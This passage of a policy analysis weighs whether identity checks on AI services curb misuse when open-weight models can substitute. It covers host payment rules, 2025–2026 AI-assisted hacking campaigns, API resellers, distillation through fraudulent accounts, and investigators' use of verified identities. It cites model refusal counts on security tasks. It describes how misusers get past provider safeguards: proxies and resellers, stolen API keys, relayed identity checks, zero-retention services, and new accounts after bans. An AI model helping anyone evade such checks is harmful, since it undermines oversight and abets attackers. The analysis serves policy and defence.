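Cloud companies and hosts set their requirements to get paid and keep out fraudsters. DigitalOcean's *Why do I need to enter a payment method?* says the company uses payment details to verify identity and protect itself against spammers and bots. Vultr, another cloud company, gives much the same reason but also accepts cryptocurrency. A card payment can be traced to a bank that knows its customer, while a cryptocurrency payment may lead to an exchange that has checked the payer's identity or may not be traceable to anyone.

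The next table compares one company that rents out processors with three services that provide access to models.

| Service | What it sells | How a customer can pay | Smallest first payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runpod | Rented processors | Card, or cryptocurrency after any required KYC check | $10 |
| Together AI | Hosted open-weight models | Card linked to a bank account | $15 |
| OpenRouter | Access to many companies' models | Card or cryptocurrency | $5 |
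| Venice | Hosted models | Includes cryptocurrency, without an account | The price of one request |

Together AI is the strictest of the three model services. Its *What are Credit Packs?* rules out prepaid and virtual cards, which are harder to trace to a person. Together AI also requires customers to keep a valid card on file even if they normally pay from a bank account, and it doesn't issue an API key until they buy their first $15 of credit.

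OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* (2026) require less at the start. A customer may have to give an email address or other contact details, must be at least 18, and can pay from a cryptocurrency wallet. Customers must also supply any further information OpenRouter reasonably requests to show that they are following a model developer's terms, and it can suspend them if they don't. They must not use a VPN to disguise their location and reach models that are closed to their region. OpenRouter may also screen requests for malware. But unless a customer opts in, it generally doesn't keep their requests after sorting them into categories, which leaves little to examine if misuse is discovered later.

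Venice comes closest to making the critics' premise true for hosted models. Its documentation, including *Crypto RPC*, says customers can pay for each request from a wallet of USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, "with no account". They give no name, email address or card. This is less private than running a model at home, because Venice still receives the requests and the payments leave a trail from the wallet. But users can send requests to a large machine without identifying themselves to its operator.

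The requirements in the table don't include a passport or selfie for customers who pay by card. A person turned away from a closed model will usually still need an account to run a top open-weight one, but opening that account requires much less proof of identity. This is nearly as good as needing no account for someone who only wants to avoid showing a passport, though having to use a bank card is still a serious drawback for someone who wants to leave no trace. A policy meant to reach either person would have to make hosts check their customers' identities too.

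### How much convenience closed models still offer

Ready-made coding agents such as Claude Code, which let a model open files, run programs and correct its own mistakes, now work with open-weight models too. They used to be a strong reason to stay with a closed model, because building a good agent takes time. Moonshot designed Kimi K3's API to be compatible with OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so a user can connect existing software to it with few changes. On Moonshot's own programming benchmark, Kimi K3 scored 72.9 with the company's Kimi Code tool and 73.7 with Claude Code. According to the transcript of Osman's AI Engineer talk, even a model on a single gaming card can now work inside Claude Code, which no local model could do a year earlier.

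Long documents are still a problem for models run at home. Kimi K3 can handle a million tokens at once, enough for a sizeable program's source code. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a guide for small businesses, tested four small models on gaming cards with contexts of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. An attacker searching a large program for flaws would have to feed it to such a model in pieces and might miss flaws that depend on distant parts of the code. A hosted copy of Kimi K3 avoids this problem if the host offers the full million-token context.

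OpenRouter doesn't guarantee that any model will be available, and customers of unofficial services may not get the model they pay for. Xi cites an audit of services that claimed to offer well-known models, in which about 46% of checks on the model's identity failed. An attacker who uses such a service to avoid proving who they are may get a weaker model without knowing it. Running a private copy avoids both problems, because nobody else can swap or withdraw the model.

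Closed models can be less convenient for sensitive work, even when the work is legitimate. Moonshot's programming benchmark has 80 tasks, some about security. Claude Fable 5 refused one and fell back to another model on 13, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10. The exact numbers deserve some caution because Moonshot designed the benchmark and competes with the developers of both models, but a security researcher who keeps getting refusals has a reason to try something else.

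The convenience reply is therefore still a reason to doubt that people will run a top model on their own machines, and to some extent that they will rent hardware to run one. It barely applies to hosted open-weight models. A closed model's main advantage over those is that it may do the job better.

### Whom small obstacles stop

There is little direct evidence on how many would-be attackers give up when they meet an obstacle of this kind. Solaiman and colleagues argue that the cost of producing large amounts of text, or high-quality text, can discourage malicious users, and that simple interfaces bring in people who lack technical skill. Their clearest example is fake sexual imagery, for which developers built easy-to-use apps on top of image models. Minors were among the users. The example suggests that difficulty had been holding some people back, and shows that it offers little protection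 once somebody builds an easy-to-use app. Solaiman and colleagues don't measure how many more people made such images because of the apps.

People who act on impulse or know only the famous chatbots are the most likely to give up. An unfamiliar website and a $15 minimum payment may be enough to stop them. They are also the least likely to carry out a difficult attack, so stopping them prevents less harm than one might expect from how many there are, except where the harm is easy to cause.

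Organised criminals can pay $2,000 to rent a server for a day if they expect to earn more than that, and a payment form does little to deter those who already deal in stolen cards or cryptocurrency. Even buying the hardware is a modest expense for a state-backed group.

A cautious attacker, who has some skill but is afraid of being traced, falls between these two. Payment requirements may not stop this person, but they can push them towards a worse model. As an invented example, suppose 100 such people fail an identity check on a closed model and all switch to open-weight ones. A hosted model gives them 60% of the closed model's success rate (r = 0.6), and a model on a gaming card gives them 10% (r = 0.1). If they all use a host, the check prevents 40% of the harm they would have done. If half of them avoid the host for fear of leaving a payment trail and use a gaming card instead, it prevents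 65%. A host that requires a bank card can therefore add to the value of another company's identity check, while a host that takes anonymous payments removes that benefit.

Cost is likely to deter fewer people each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming had been falling by a factor of five to ten a year. If the same holds for hacking, a Firefox attack that cost Epoch AI $1,000 in October 2026 will cost between $100 and $200 a year later.

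## Which models known attackers, resellers and copiers have used

The best evidence of what attackers do, rather than what prices and test scores suggest they could switch to, comes from a handful of hacking campaigns in 2025 and 2026 in which investigators learned which models the attackers were using. Some evidence about substitution also comes from people who pay resellers for closed models they can't get directly, and from AI developers who use closed models in bulk to train their own. Hardly any of this evidence follows one person from a refusal to a substitute, so we have to infer the share who switch from the models people chose.

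### The attacks on South Korean financial firms

Between late September and early October 2026, a hacker broke into several South Korean financial firms and copied customer records. Shinhan Bank reported a breach affecting 25,000 people, and Yegaram Savings Bank reported one affecting 40,000 (Coker, 2026, *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*). By 22 October, regulators had confirmed hacking incidents at 16 firms, which exposed the personal information of roughly 100,000 people (Moon, 2026, *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*). Nobody has confirmed how many of the 16 firms this hacker hit.

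CrowdStrike published its findings on 7 October in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). The attacker used two programs and at least three language models, and news reports often confused the programs with the models.

The first program, ARTEX, automates penetration testing, which means trying to break into a network to find its weaknesses. A Chinese security engineer had published it on the code-sharing site GitHub earlier in the year. ARTEX connects to an outside language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek, according to AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026). The second program was Anthropic's Claude Code, running at least partly on other companies' models.

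| Program | Model behind it | Developer | Open-weight or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEX | DeepSeek v4.1-flash | DeepSeek | Open-weight |
| Claude Code, some sessions | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Open-weight |
| Claude Code, some sessions | Grok 4.6 | xAI | Closed |
| Claude Code, other sessions | Not stated | Unknown | Unknown |

Many accounts of the case in the last row, including CrowdStrike's own, mention Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) points out that the published findings name only GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 as models behind Claude Code. The Claude Code session histories on the attacker's server don't prove that a Claude model wrote the answers, though the attacker may well have used one in some sessions.

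The attacker mainly used ARTEX to find weaknesses and get into particular services. The attacker entered one bank through a loan enquiry service for brokers, and another through a system that let employees work from their phones. Moon asked CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers what the AI had enabled this fairly unskilled person to do, and Meyers replied, "All of it." That included finding flaws in websites and exploiting the way they passed commands to their databases, which used to take specialist knowledge. Meyers also blamed the banks for the very poor security of the systems the attacker entered.

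CrowdStrike traced the attacks to a single internet address. An open folder on the server there contained instructions for Claude Code, and the instructions mentioned a second server, in Hong Kong. More open folders on that server contained session histories and ARTEX settings. In one session the user had asked for a security researcher's CV and given an age of 26, a university and a home city in Guangdong province. These details may be false. The user had first given a birth date in 2007, which doesn't fit the age, and a man who answered the phone number in CrowdStrike's report told Reuters he knew nothing about the matter.

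This case gives critics of identity checks considerable support. The main model came from a developer that publishes its weights, and the word "flash" suggests it was not that developer's strongest. It was still good enough, because breaking into neglected side systems requires a fixed level of capability. A passport check on Claude or GPT would probably have prevented little of the harm. If the suspect does live in China, Anthropic's regional rules already excluded them, and the attacks may be an example of substitution, where a person whom one company shuts out succeeds with the next best model.

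The evidence gives much less support to the critics' second premise, that attackers can run these models without an account. Bot Mutiny quotes CrowdStrike as saying that the attacker "likely accessed DeepSeek via the likely LLM API proxy/reseller". Grok 4.6 is closed, so it must have run on someone else's machines, and there is no sign that the attacker ran GLM-5.3 on their own hardware. The attacker used open-weight models for most of the known work, but as a hosted service. At least one company handled the requests and could have asked who was sending them. A check by DeepSeek might have identified only the reseller.

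The use of Grok is harder to interpret because the published findings give no reason for it. The attacker may have found it better than the open-weight models for some tasks, cheaper, or just conveniently available.

After the attacks, ARTEX's developer took the project private and said there would be no more public versions or support, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). Versions that other people had built from the code stayed available in English and Korean. Hacking software is as hard to recall as model weights, and it makes a modest model more useful to people who couldn't have built such a tool themselves. Geller's *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike expects low-skilled hackers to become much more dangerous within a year.

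### What other hackers chose

A year before the bank attacks, a far better organised group had used a closed model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, with a few successes. Claude did most of the work, and people stepped in only at a few decision points. The hackers could have used DeepSeek, but they chose an American model whose developer could read the logs and close the accounts, as Anthropic eventually did. They are unlikely to have accepted that risk if the open-weight models of the time had been as good. AISI tested open-weight models from that period and found them 6–10 months behind closed models at hacking.

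Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that the same way of working has since spread to every kind of attacker the company investigated. A group linked to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its agents checked whether security products detected its malware, and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer did. Otto (2026), in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, describes another operation in the report, in which Chinese undergraduates had Claude search for flaws around the clock and found more than a dozen possible new ones in a month.

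All the hackers in Anthropic's report used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its stronger Fable and Mythos models, and credits their safeguards. The safeguards may be the reason, but attackers may also not have needed those models or been able to get them. Mythos Preview, for example, was available only to selected defenders.

CrowdStrike's work on four other groups, active between May and August 2026, is less one-sided because CrowdStrike doesn't sell any of the models. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which relays a WIRED article, reports that the groups mostly used versions of Claude, along with some of DeepSeek's open-weight models. One group, working in Spanish and English, combined Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and compromised at least 15 organisations while targeting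 Argentine health care. A Chinese-speaking group that broke into government systems in Brazil and Colombia relied mainly on Claude Opus 4.8, which it reached through a proxy service in China.

By October, at least one large campaign was relying mainly on DeepSeek. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a China-linked group that ran ARTEX agents on it, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the group targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries and American defence and semiconductor firms, and that CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside nine of them. A human operator directed the agents throughout. No government or victim had publicly confirmed the findings by early November.

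| Campaign | Main model | Other models | How the attackers reached them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, reported November 2025 | Claude | None reported | Accounts with Anthropic |
| Spanish- and English-speaking group, summer 2026 | Not stated | Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not stated |
| Chinese-speaking group, summer 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek Chat | Proxy service, for Claude |
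| South Korean financial firms, autumn 2026 | DeepSeek v4.1-flash | GLM-5.3, Grok 4.6, possibly Claude | Probably a reseller, for DeepSeek |
| Vapor Panda, October 2026 | DeepSeek | One unidentified commercial model | Not stated |

The shift from Claude towards DeepSeek is to be expected as open-weight models improve, but five campaigns by different people are far too few to establish a trend. The last two also used the same tool, ARTEX, and its users in China would naturally choose a Chinese model.

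The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 told Bloomberg that Chinese hackers like DeepSeek's models because they perform well and are easy to customise (Deccan Chronicle, *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say*, 2026). TeamT5 also found that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work. The four groups that CrowdStrike studied used several models partly because some refuse fewer requests than others, even among models from the same company.

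Cost is another likely reason. In one Vapor Panda intrusion, the agents that planned the attack took in about 1.4 billion tokens. At the rates AISI calculated for its simulated network attacks, those tokens would cost about $1,190 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $17 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A state could easily afford either sum, but the difference adds up for a group with 200 targets. A criminal paying for many failed attempts would notice it sooner.

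The four groups almost always used older models, and Meyers remarked that legitimate users also save money this way. This supports the critics' argument, because an attacker who is content with a six-month-old closed model can get by with an open-weight model that trails by six months. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 on AISI's short hacking tasks, and the Spanish- and English-speaking group used both. If an identity check had shut that group out of Claude, the group would still have had a replacement for much of the work. It might have struggled more with long attacks, where DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse in AISI's tests.

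Several of these attackers would have been hard to stop with an identity check. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, stole API keys for AI services from companies they broke into. They then used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack others, and an identity check on that account would have verified the company that owned it.

### Why the known cases are a biased sample

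Companies can only look for misuse on their own services, so every case in Anthropic's threat reports involves Claude. This would be true even if most hackers had moved to open-weight models.

A count of known cases can overstate how often attackers use closed models. Suppose 20 of 100 hacking campaigns use closed models and 80 use downloaded ones. The companies behind the closed models find half of the 20, or 10, and outside investigators find 5% of the 80, or 4. Closed models then account for 10 of the 14 known cases, or 71%, although their true share is 20%.

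Anthropic describes its cases of Claude misuse as "examples of the most notable and novel threat activity" it has found, so they are not a random sample even of that misuse. Counting them can't show how often ordinary criminals succeed or which model they prefer.

CrowdStrike's cases have a different bias, toward careless attackers. All four groups from the summer and the hacker of the South Korean firms had left their servers open to anyone who looked, and Vapor Panda's server was sometimes exposed. The sample misses more careful attackers, who are probably the most likely to run a model on their own hardware. The lack of any confirmed case of local hosting among these campaigns is therefore weak evidence that attackers don't do it. CrowdStrike itself thinks the known cases of AI hacking are a small part of the total, according to an interview by 방 (2026), in *크라우드스트라이크 "알려진 AI해킹 빙산 일각...6개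 에이전트 추적*.

TeamT5 admits that investigators can't always tell which model an attacker used. Some errors may make open-weight models look more popular than they are. Otto reports Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. If so, a hacker who paid for DeepSeek could have been getting help from Claude without knowing it.

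The known cases show that some attackers succeed with open-weight models and that others go to some trouble to use closed ones. They aren't enough to estimate s, the share of refused users who switch, so anyone who needs a value has to assume a range and check whether the answer changes within it.

### The market in resold access

Demand for resold access is another test of whether open-weight models are good substitutes for closed ones. If they were, few people would pay a reseller for unauthorised access.

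Okta, a company that sells login and identity software, studied resellers of AI API access in mid-2026. A reseller collects many accounts, often by signing up fraudulently for free trials or credits, and sends its customers' requests through them. Each customer gets a key to the reseller's own API. Many resellers take cryptocurrency and ask for no personal information.

Okta found more than half a dozen such services advertised on underground forums and messaging platforms. Two of them had accidentally revealed their user numbers. One had 881 users, of whom 872 were active, and the other had fewer than 1,000. The Chinese-language market appears to be much larger, because the leading American models aren't officially available in China.

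Okta lists cost, access and anonymity among the reasons people buy from resellers. Resold access is often cheaper than using an open-weight model, which makes it harder to judge whether buyers would switch to one. One service charged 5–15% of the official price for Claude models, including Opus 4.6. The table applies those percentages to AISI's cost estimate for a simulated network attack of 100 million tokens.

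| Model and seller | Cost of 100 million tokens |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, official price | About $85 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, resold | $4.25–12.75 |
| GLM-5.2, official price | About $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, official price | $1.19 |

A low price may explain why someone buys resold Claude instead of GLM-5.2, but resold Claude costs about 4 to 11 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro. Other legal options are cheap too. Z.ai charges $0.15 per million input tokens for GLM-5.3-Flash, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026).

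Buyers of resold access also take risks they could avoid with an open-weight model. The reseller can read everything they send and may sell it. The service can shut down when a developer closes the accounts behind it, and the reseller may secretly substitute a cheaper model for the one it advertised. People in China accept these risks even though the world's best open-weight models are legally available there, which is good evidence that those models don't fully replace Claude or GPT for them.

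Most of these buyers probably aren't attackers. Okta mentions coding, analysis, software testing and research among the uses driving demand, along with hunting for vulnerabilities. The market is therefore mainly evidence about whether people doing ordinary work will substitute one model for another, and a fraudster may not share a programmer's reasons for preferring Claude. The Chinese-speaking group in CrowdStrike's study is better evidence about attackers, because it had DeepSeek available and still used a proxy to reach Claude.

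Instead of giving up or switching models, a refused user can also buy resold access. A check is worth having because users prefer closed models, but that preference also creates demand for resellers who get round the check. In the formula, resale lowers b, the share of attempts that a check stops. In the earlier example with a poor substitute, a check that stopped 60% of attempts prevented 43.8 units of harm. If half of the people stopped buy resold access instead, the check stops only 30% of attempts and prevents 21.9 units.

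Identity checks might hurt resellers more than any single customer, because a reseller needs a steady supply of accounts. Anthropic began checking some users in April 2026, and Okta still called the market "thriving" in July, but because only some users were checked, this is weak evidence of what checking every account would do. Okta recommends requiring passkeys, login credentials that are tied to a device and hard to create in bulk, though it concedes that they won't stop a determined person from opening an account. Okta sells passkey support, so it has an interest in the advice, but a measure against automated sign-ups could hinder resellers without requiring honest customers to show a passport.

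### Developers who copy closed models

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from doing this with Claude, and in February 2026 the company accused three Chinese developers of doing so through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and an answer.

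| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning and grading of answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use |

A fraudster can use any model that writes convincing text, but a developer trying to catch up with Claude wants Claude's answers, which an open-weight model that trails Claude can't supply. The standard objection to identity checks, that people can switch to an open-weight model, therefore fails for these developers. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

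For copiers, then, r is close to zero with open-weight models, so an identity check keeps nearly all the value it would have if those models didn't exist. But a developer that loses access to Claude could copy GPT or Gemini instead, so checks by one company alone may mostly move the copying to other closed models.

An identity check also has to stop copiers, who have much larger budgets than most misusers and buy access from the same kind of reseller. One network that Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers, which made the copying harder to spot. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. The accounts were spread across Anthropic's own API and the cloud companies that also sell Claude, so a check on only one of those routes would leave the others open.

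Before it published the February report, Anthropic had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which copiers had exploited most often. The copying continued on a larger scale. Anthropic's September report accuses seven Chinese developers, and operators affiliated with Alibaba peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, according to Otto. At that rate, they would have matched the total in the February report in under six days. It isn't clear whether the peak came before or after Anthropic introduced its ID checks in April, or whether any of the accounts had been through one.

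Requiring a different real person for each account would make such an operation harder, but perhaps not by much. If people will lend their passport and face for $200 each, 3,500 accounts would cost $700,000, which Alibaba could easily afford. Replacing closed accounts would be harder. If Anthropic finds and closes 5% of the accounts each day, the operators need 175 new people a day, or more than 5,000 a month, and a rule like OpenAI's would stop them from using anyone twice. An identity check is therefore much more useful against copiers if the company is also good at detecting them.

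Providers can detect copiers without identity documents. Copiers send huge numbers of similar requests aimed at a few abilities, often with coordinated timing and shared payment methods. Anthropic used data attached to the requests to trace some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers.

### Whether less copying would lengthen the lag

If copying Claude helps open-weight developers catch up, a check that hinders copying also makes open-weight models worse substitutes for closed ones for a while. Every other check on closed models would then be more valuable. Companies would also have some influence over how far open-weight models lag behind.

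Anthropic says that the rapid progress of these Chinese developers depends "in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models", but it doesn't estimate the effect in months. It has a commercial interest in the claim and also uses it to defend American restrictions on chip exports. The US government shares at least some of the concern. On 8 September, the National Security Agency and other agencies issued a joint advisory about Chinese companies' distillation of American models.

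Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder says Moonshot could copy only what Anthropic's filters let through, which could explain why Kimi K3 is weak at writing exploits. If both are right, that weakness is some indirect evidence that distillation explains much of the model's general ability, and that blocking it would leave a similar gap there.

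Other evidence fits this explanation less well. GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes into working attacks only a few months after Claude Mythos Preview had done similar work. Anthropic's filters should have kept examples of such attacks out of any training data taken from Claude, so Z.ai must have got that ability some other way, perhaps from general programming skill, some of which it may have copied. Kimi K3 might also have been weak at exploits simply because they are hard and Moonshot hadn't concentrated on them.

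The amount of copying is a poor guide to its effect. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are tiny compared with the trillions of tokens used to train large language models, but a small set of good examples near the end of training can change a model a lot. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges could have had less effect than DeepSeek's if most of them repeated the same few skills. The cleanest test would be to train the same model with and without Claude's answers and compare the results. Only the developers could do that, and those accused of copying have little reason to publish the results.

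Even a short delay would prevent some harm. In the earlier example, where a company keeps a check on one model for a year, the check prevented an average of 22.2 units of harm per 100 attempts with a four-month lag. Each extra month of lag adds 2.7 units, so if less copying lengthened the lag to five months, the check would prevent about 12% more harm. An extra week would add about 3%.

Those figures leave out people who never try to use the closed model. An attacker who would have gone straight to the next open-weight release also has to wait for it, which gives defenders more time to fix flaws. Honest users wait too. A delayed Kimi or GLM release hurts a hospital that can't send its records to an outside company, or a start-up that can't afford Claude, and the formula doesn't count that harm either.

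## Identity as evidence after misuse

An identity check that turns nobody away can still reduce harm, because it gives investigators a name to start from when they learn of misuse. This benefit remains for misuse of closed models even when open-weight models are available. But the name helps only if the company holds a genuine identity, keeps logs, notices the misuse and links it to a person. The company or the police must then act, for instance with a ban, a warning to other companies or a prosecution.

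No public case has yet depended on an identity that an AI company had verified. OpenAI's check began in April 2025 and Anthropic's a year later, and prosecutions often take years, so the lack of cases doesn't prove that the records are useless. For now, the argument for them has to rely on partial evidence from AI companies and on comparisons with other industries.

### Where the chain breaks

Each link has failed in at least one known case. The table's detection failure comes from OpenAI, and the others come from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report.

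| Link | Known failure |
|---|---|
| Genuine identity | A hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on API keys stolen from other customers |
| Retained logs | A platform for virologists reached Claude through a service that kept no record of requests |
| Detection | OpenAI missed a banned user's second account until after she had killed eight people |
| Link to a person | One Claude account served more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller |
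| Consequence | Anthropic identified two hackers as students in China, and banned their accounts |

An attacker with a stolen key can pass the identity check and also mislead investigators, because the logs link the activity to the key's owner. The hacktivist, who broke into at least 14 organisations, mixed malicious requests with the key owners' ordinary traffic.

Attackers can steal a completed identity check as well as an API key. According to Anthropic's report, a Russian-speaking criminal sent victims to fake verification pages that forwarded everything the victims entered to the real ones. The victims completed a genuine identity check, and the criminal captured their documents and the verified session. Requiring a physical passport and a selfie doesn't prevent this, since the victim supplies both. Anthropic doesn't report anyone using this method against an AI company.

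Logs can be missing even when the customer's identity is real. Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store their requests and answers. The virology platform used such a service to hide what its users were asking. The platform served dozens of researchers, some with links to military institutions, in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic discovered it because a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application, which proposed to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. A filter can work without stored logs, but investigators need them to find out what else a customer asked.

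Prosecution is often beyond the company's control. The six weapons-related cases in Anthropic's report involved people in China, Russia and Yemen, whom American prosecutors would struggle to bring to court. Some may have been working for the governments that would have to hand them over.

If each of the five links independently held 80% of the time, the whole chain would hold about a third of the time. A company can ban an account without knowing who owns it, so bans are much easier to achieve than prosecutions. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, which were only some of its bans. Governments made 22 requests for user data, covering 63 accounts, in the second half of 2025, according to Anthropic's *Government Requests Report*. Those figures exclude intelligence that Anthropic gives authorities on its own initiative.

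### What police ask for

OpenAI gets many more requests, and the number is growing quickly. Its *Report on Government Requests for User Data* gives figures for late 2024, a later edition covers late 2025, and the company's *Trust & transparency* page has the latest ones.

| Period | Account details | Content | Emergencies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 | 71 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 | 309 |
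| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | 794 |

Requests for account details, such as a user's name, email address and payment records, made up 78% of the total in early 2026. An identity check could help most with these requests, because a verified name usually leads to a person, while an email address may not. In late 2025 OpenAI handed over data in response to 65% of requests for account details and 83% of requests for content. The counts don't show how many investigations the data helped, or how many concerned misuse of AI.

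The best-known American case had little to do with misuse of AI. While chatting with an undercover agent, the administrator of several websites that hosted child sexual abuse material described some of his ChatGPT prompts and the answers. The government then obtained a warrant for the account behind the prompts, as Pfefferkorn (2025) recounts in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*. It was the first known federal search warrant of its kind, and OpenAI responded with a spreadsheet of data. Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025) identifies the case as U.S. v. Hoehner, in Maine.

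With a verified name, the agents could have identified the suspect directly. According to Red Hot Cyber, they identified him without one because he had revealed enough about himself in the chats.

Police sometimes know a person's name and need to find their account. OpenAI's *Civil user data requests* warns lawyers in civil cases that the company may be unable to find an account from a name, phone number or IP address alone. Its *Law enforcement policy* (2025) likewise requires police to identify the account unambiguously. A register of verified users would make searches by name easier, though OpenAI can already find a suspect's account in some cases. After the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, it found an account that it believed belonged to the suspect and told the police, according to eWEEK's *Florida AG’s OpenAI Probe Expands Beyond FSU Shooting Claims*.

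A verified name would add most when a company has evidence of misuse but doesn't know who was responsible. Anthropic banned someone who was mass-producing fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics, and it still doesn't know who that was. The operation looked entirely domestic, so the operator might well have passed an identity check under their own name. Anthropic also failed to identify a user in China who was working on an anti-torpedo weapon. That user was already breaking Anthropic's regional rules and would have needed a false identity or a reseller to pass a check.

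Verified names also make surveillance easier. Pfefferkorn thinks the Maine warrant was properly limited to one user but worries about "reverse prompt warrants", which are warrants for the details of everyone who had typed a certain request. If the accounts are verified, such a warrant produces a list of real people. Stanford CIS (2026) argues that American law treats prompts and answers as the contents of communications, for which police typically need a search warrant. Police can often get a name and payment details with a subpoena, which is easier to obtain. An identity check therefore adds information that has weaker legal protection than the prompts and answers.

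### Deterrence and the evidence from SIM cards

Nobody has measured whether identity checks deter people from misusing AI. Some misusers do care about staying anonymous. A researcher who used Claude to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals signed up through a privacy-focused email service with an auto-generated username, and connected through a server in the United States. A passport check might have made this person give up, or it might have led them to use a reseller, as other researchers in Anthropic's report had done.

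Compulsory SIM card registration is a useful comparison because it also tries to reduce crime by attaching names to a service that almost everyone uses honestly. By January 2020, 155 countries had laws requiring it, according to Privacy International's *SIM card registration*. The mobile operators' trade body, GSMA, found no empirical evidence that registration directly reduces crime (*Mandatory registration of prepaid SIM cards*, 2016). Operators have a reason to oppose registration because they have to carry it out. But ENACT (2020), a research programme on organised crime in Africa, also found no evidence that registration reduces crime or helps law enforcement. *Missed Connections*, an evaluation in a law journal, calls supporters' evidence largely anecdotal.

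Mexico introduced mandatory SIM registration in 2009 and repealed it three years later. An official assessment had found that it didn't help prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, according to a GSMA paper quoted in Statewatch's *History repeats itself with calls to introduce mandatory SIM registration*. Criminals can get round the rule by having someone else buy the SIM card. Cerillion's *From anonymity to accountability* says extortion rose by 40% while the rule was in force, but without a comparison group we can't tell whether it would have risen even faster without registration.

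One anecdote in favour of identity checks comes from Niger. After kidnappers took two French nationals from the capital in 2011, investigators followed their route to Mali through phone and SIM card traces, according to a police source in AFP's *Niger cuts off third of mobile phones to stop crime* (2013). Niger's drive to make phone users show identity papers came later, in 2013, so the case is better evidence for keeping records than for attaching verified names to them.

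None of this proves that SIM registration has no effect. A national law usually covers everyone at about the same time, leaving no unregistered group for comparison, and crime rates change for many other reasons. The comparison with AI is strongest on evasion, because criminals can borrow an identity for an API account much as they can for a SIM card. It is weaker on the value of the records, because phone records show who called whom, while an AI company's logs can show exactly what a person asked for. A name attached to those logs is therefore better evidence.

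### Bans that hold

A ban works only if the person can't easily come back. On 10 February 2026, a shooter in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, killed eight people and then herself, as CP24's *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account after ban* (2026) reports. OpenAI had shut down her account eight months earlier for breaking its usage policy. In a letter to a Canadian minister, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president for global policy, wrote that staff had reviewed the account but hadn't told the police because they decided it didn't show credible and imminent planning. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but the company discovered her second account only after her name became public.

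If OpenAI had required ID from every ChatGPT user and allowed one account per person, as it does for organisation verification, the second account would have been much harder to open. It is unclear whether that would have prevented any harm, because the letter doesn't say what she used the account for, and she could have switched to another chatbot. The decision not to call the police may have mattered more. O'Leary says OpenAI would refer the same account under its current rules, and a verified name would make such a referral easier to act on.

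Courts are also starting to rely on bans. In April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account suspended after his ex-girlfriend said he had used ChatGPT to harass her, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order gives her limited protection if he can open another account with a new email address.

Organised misusers routinely return after being banned. The operator of the virology platform regained access to Claude within days of Anthropic's ban in May 2026, and within weeks was using new subscriptions under new identities. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of these identities had passed an ID check. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a banned influence operation, probably Russian, that also came back.

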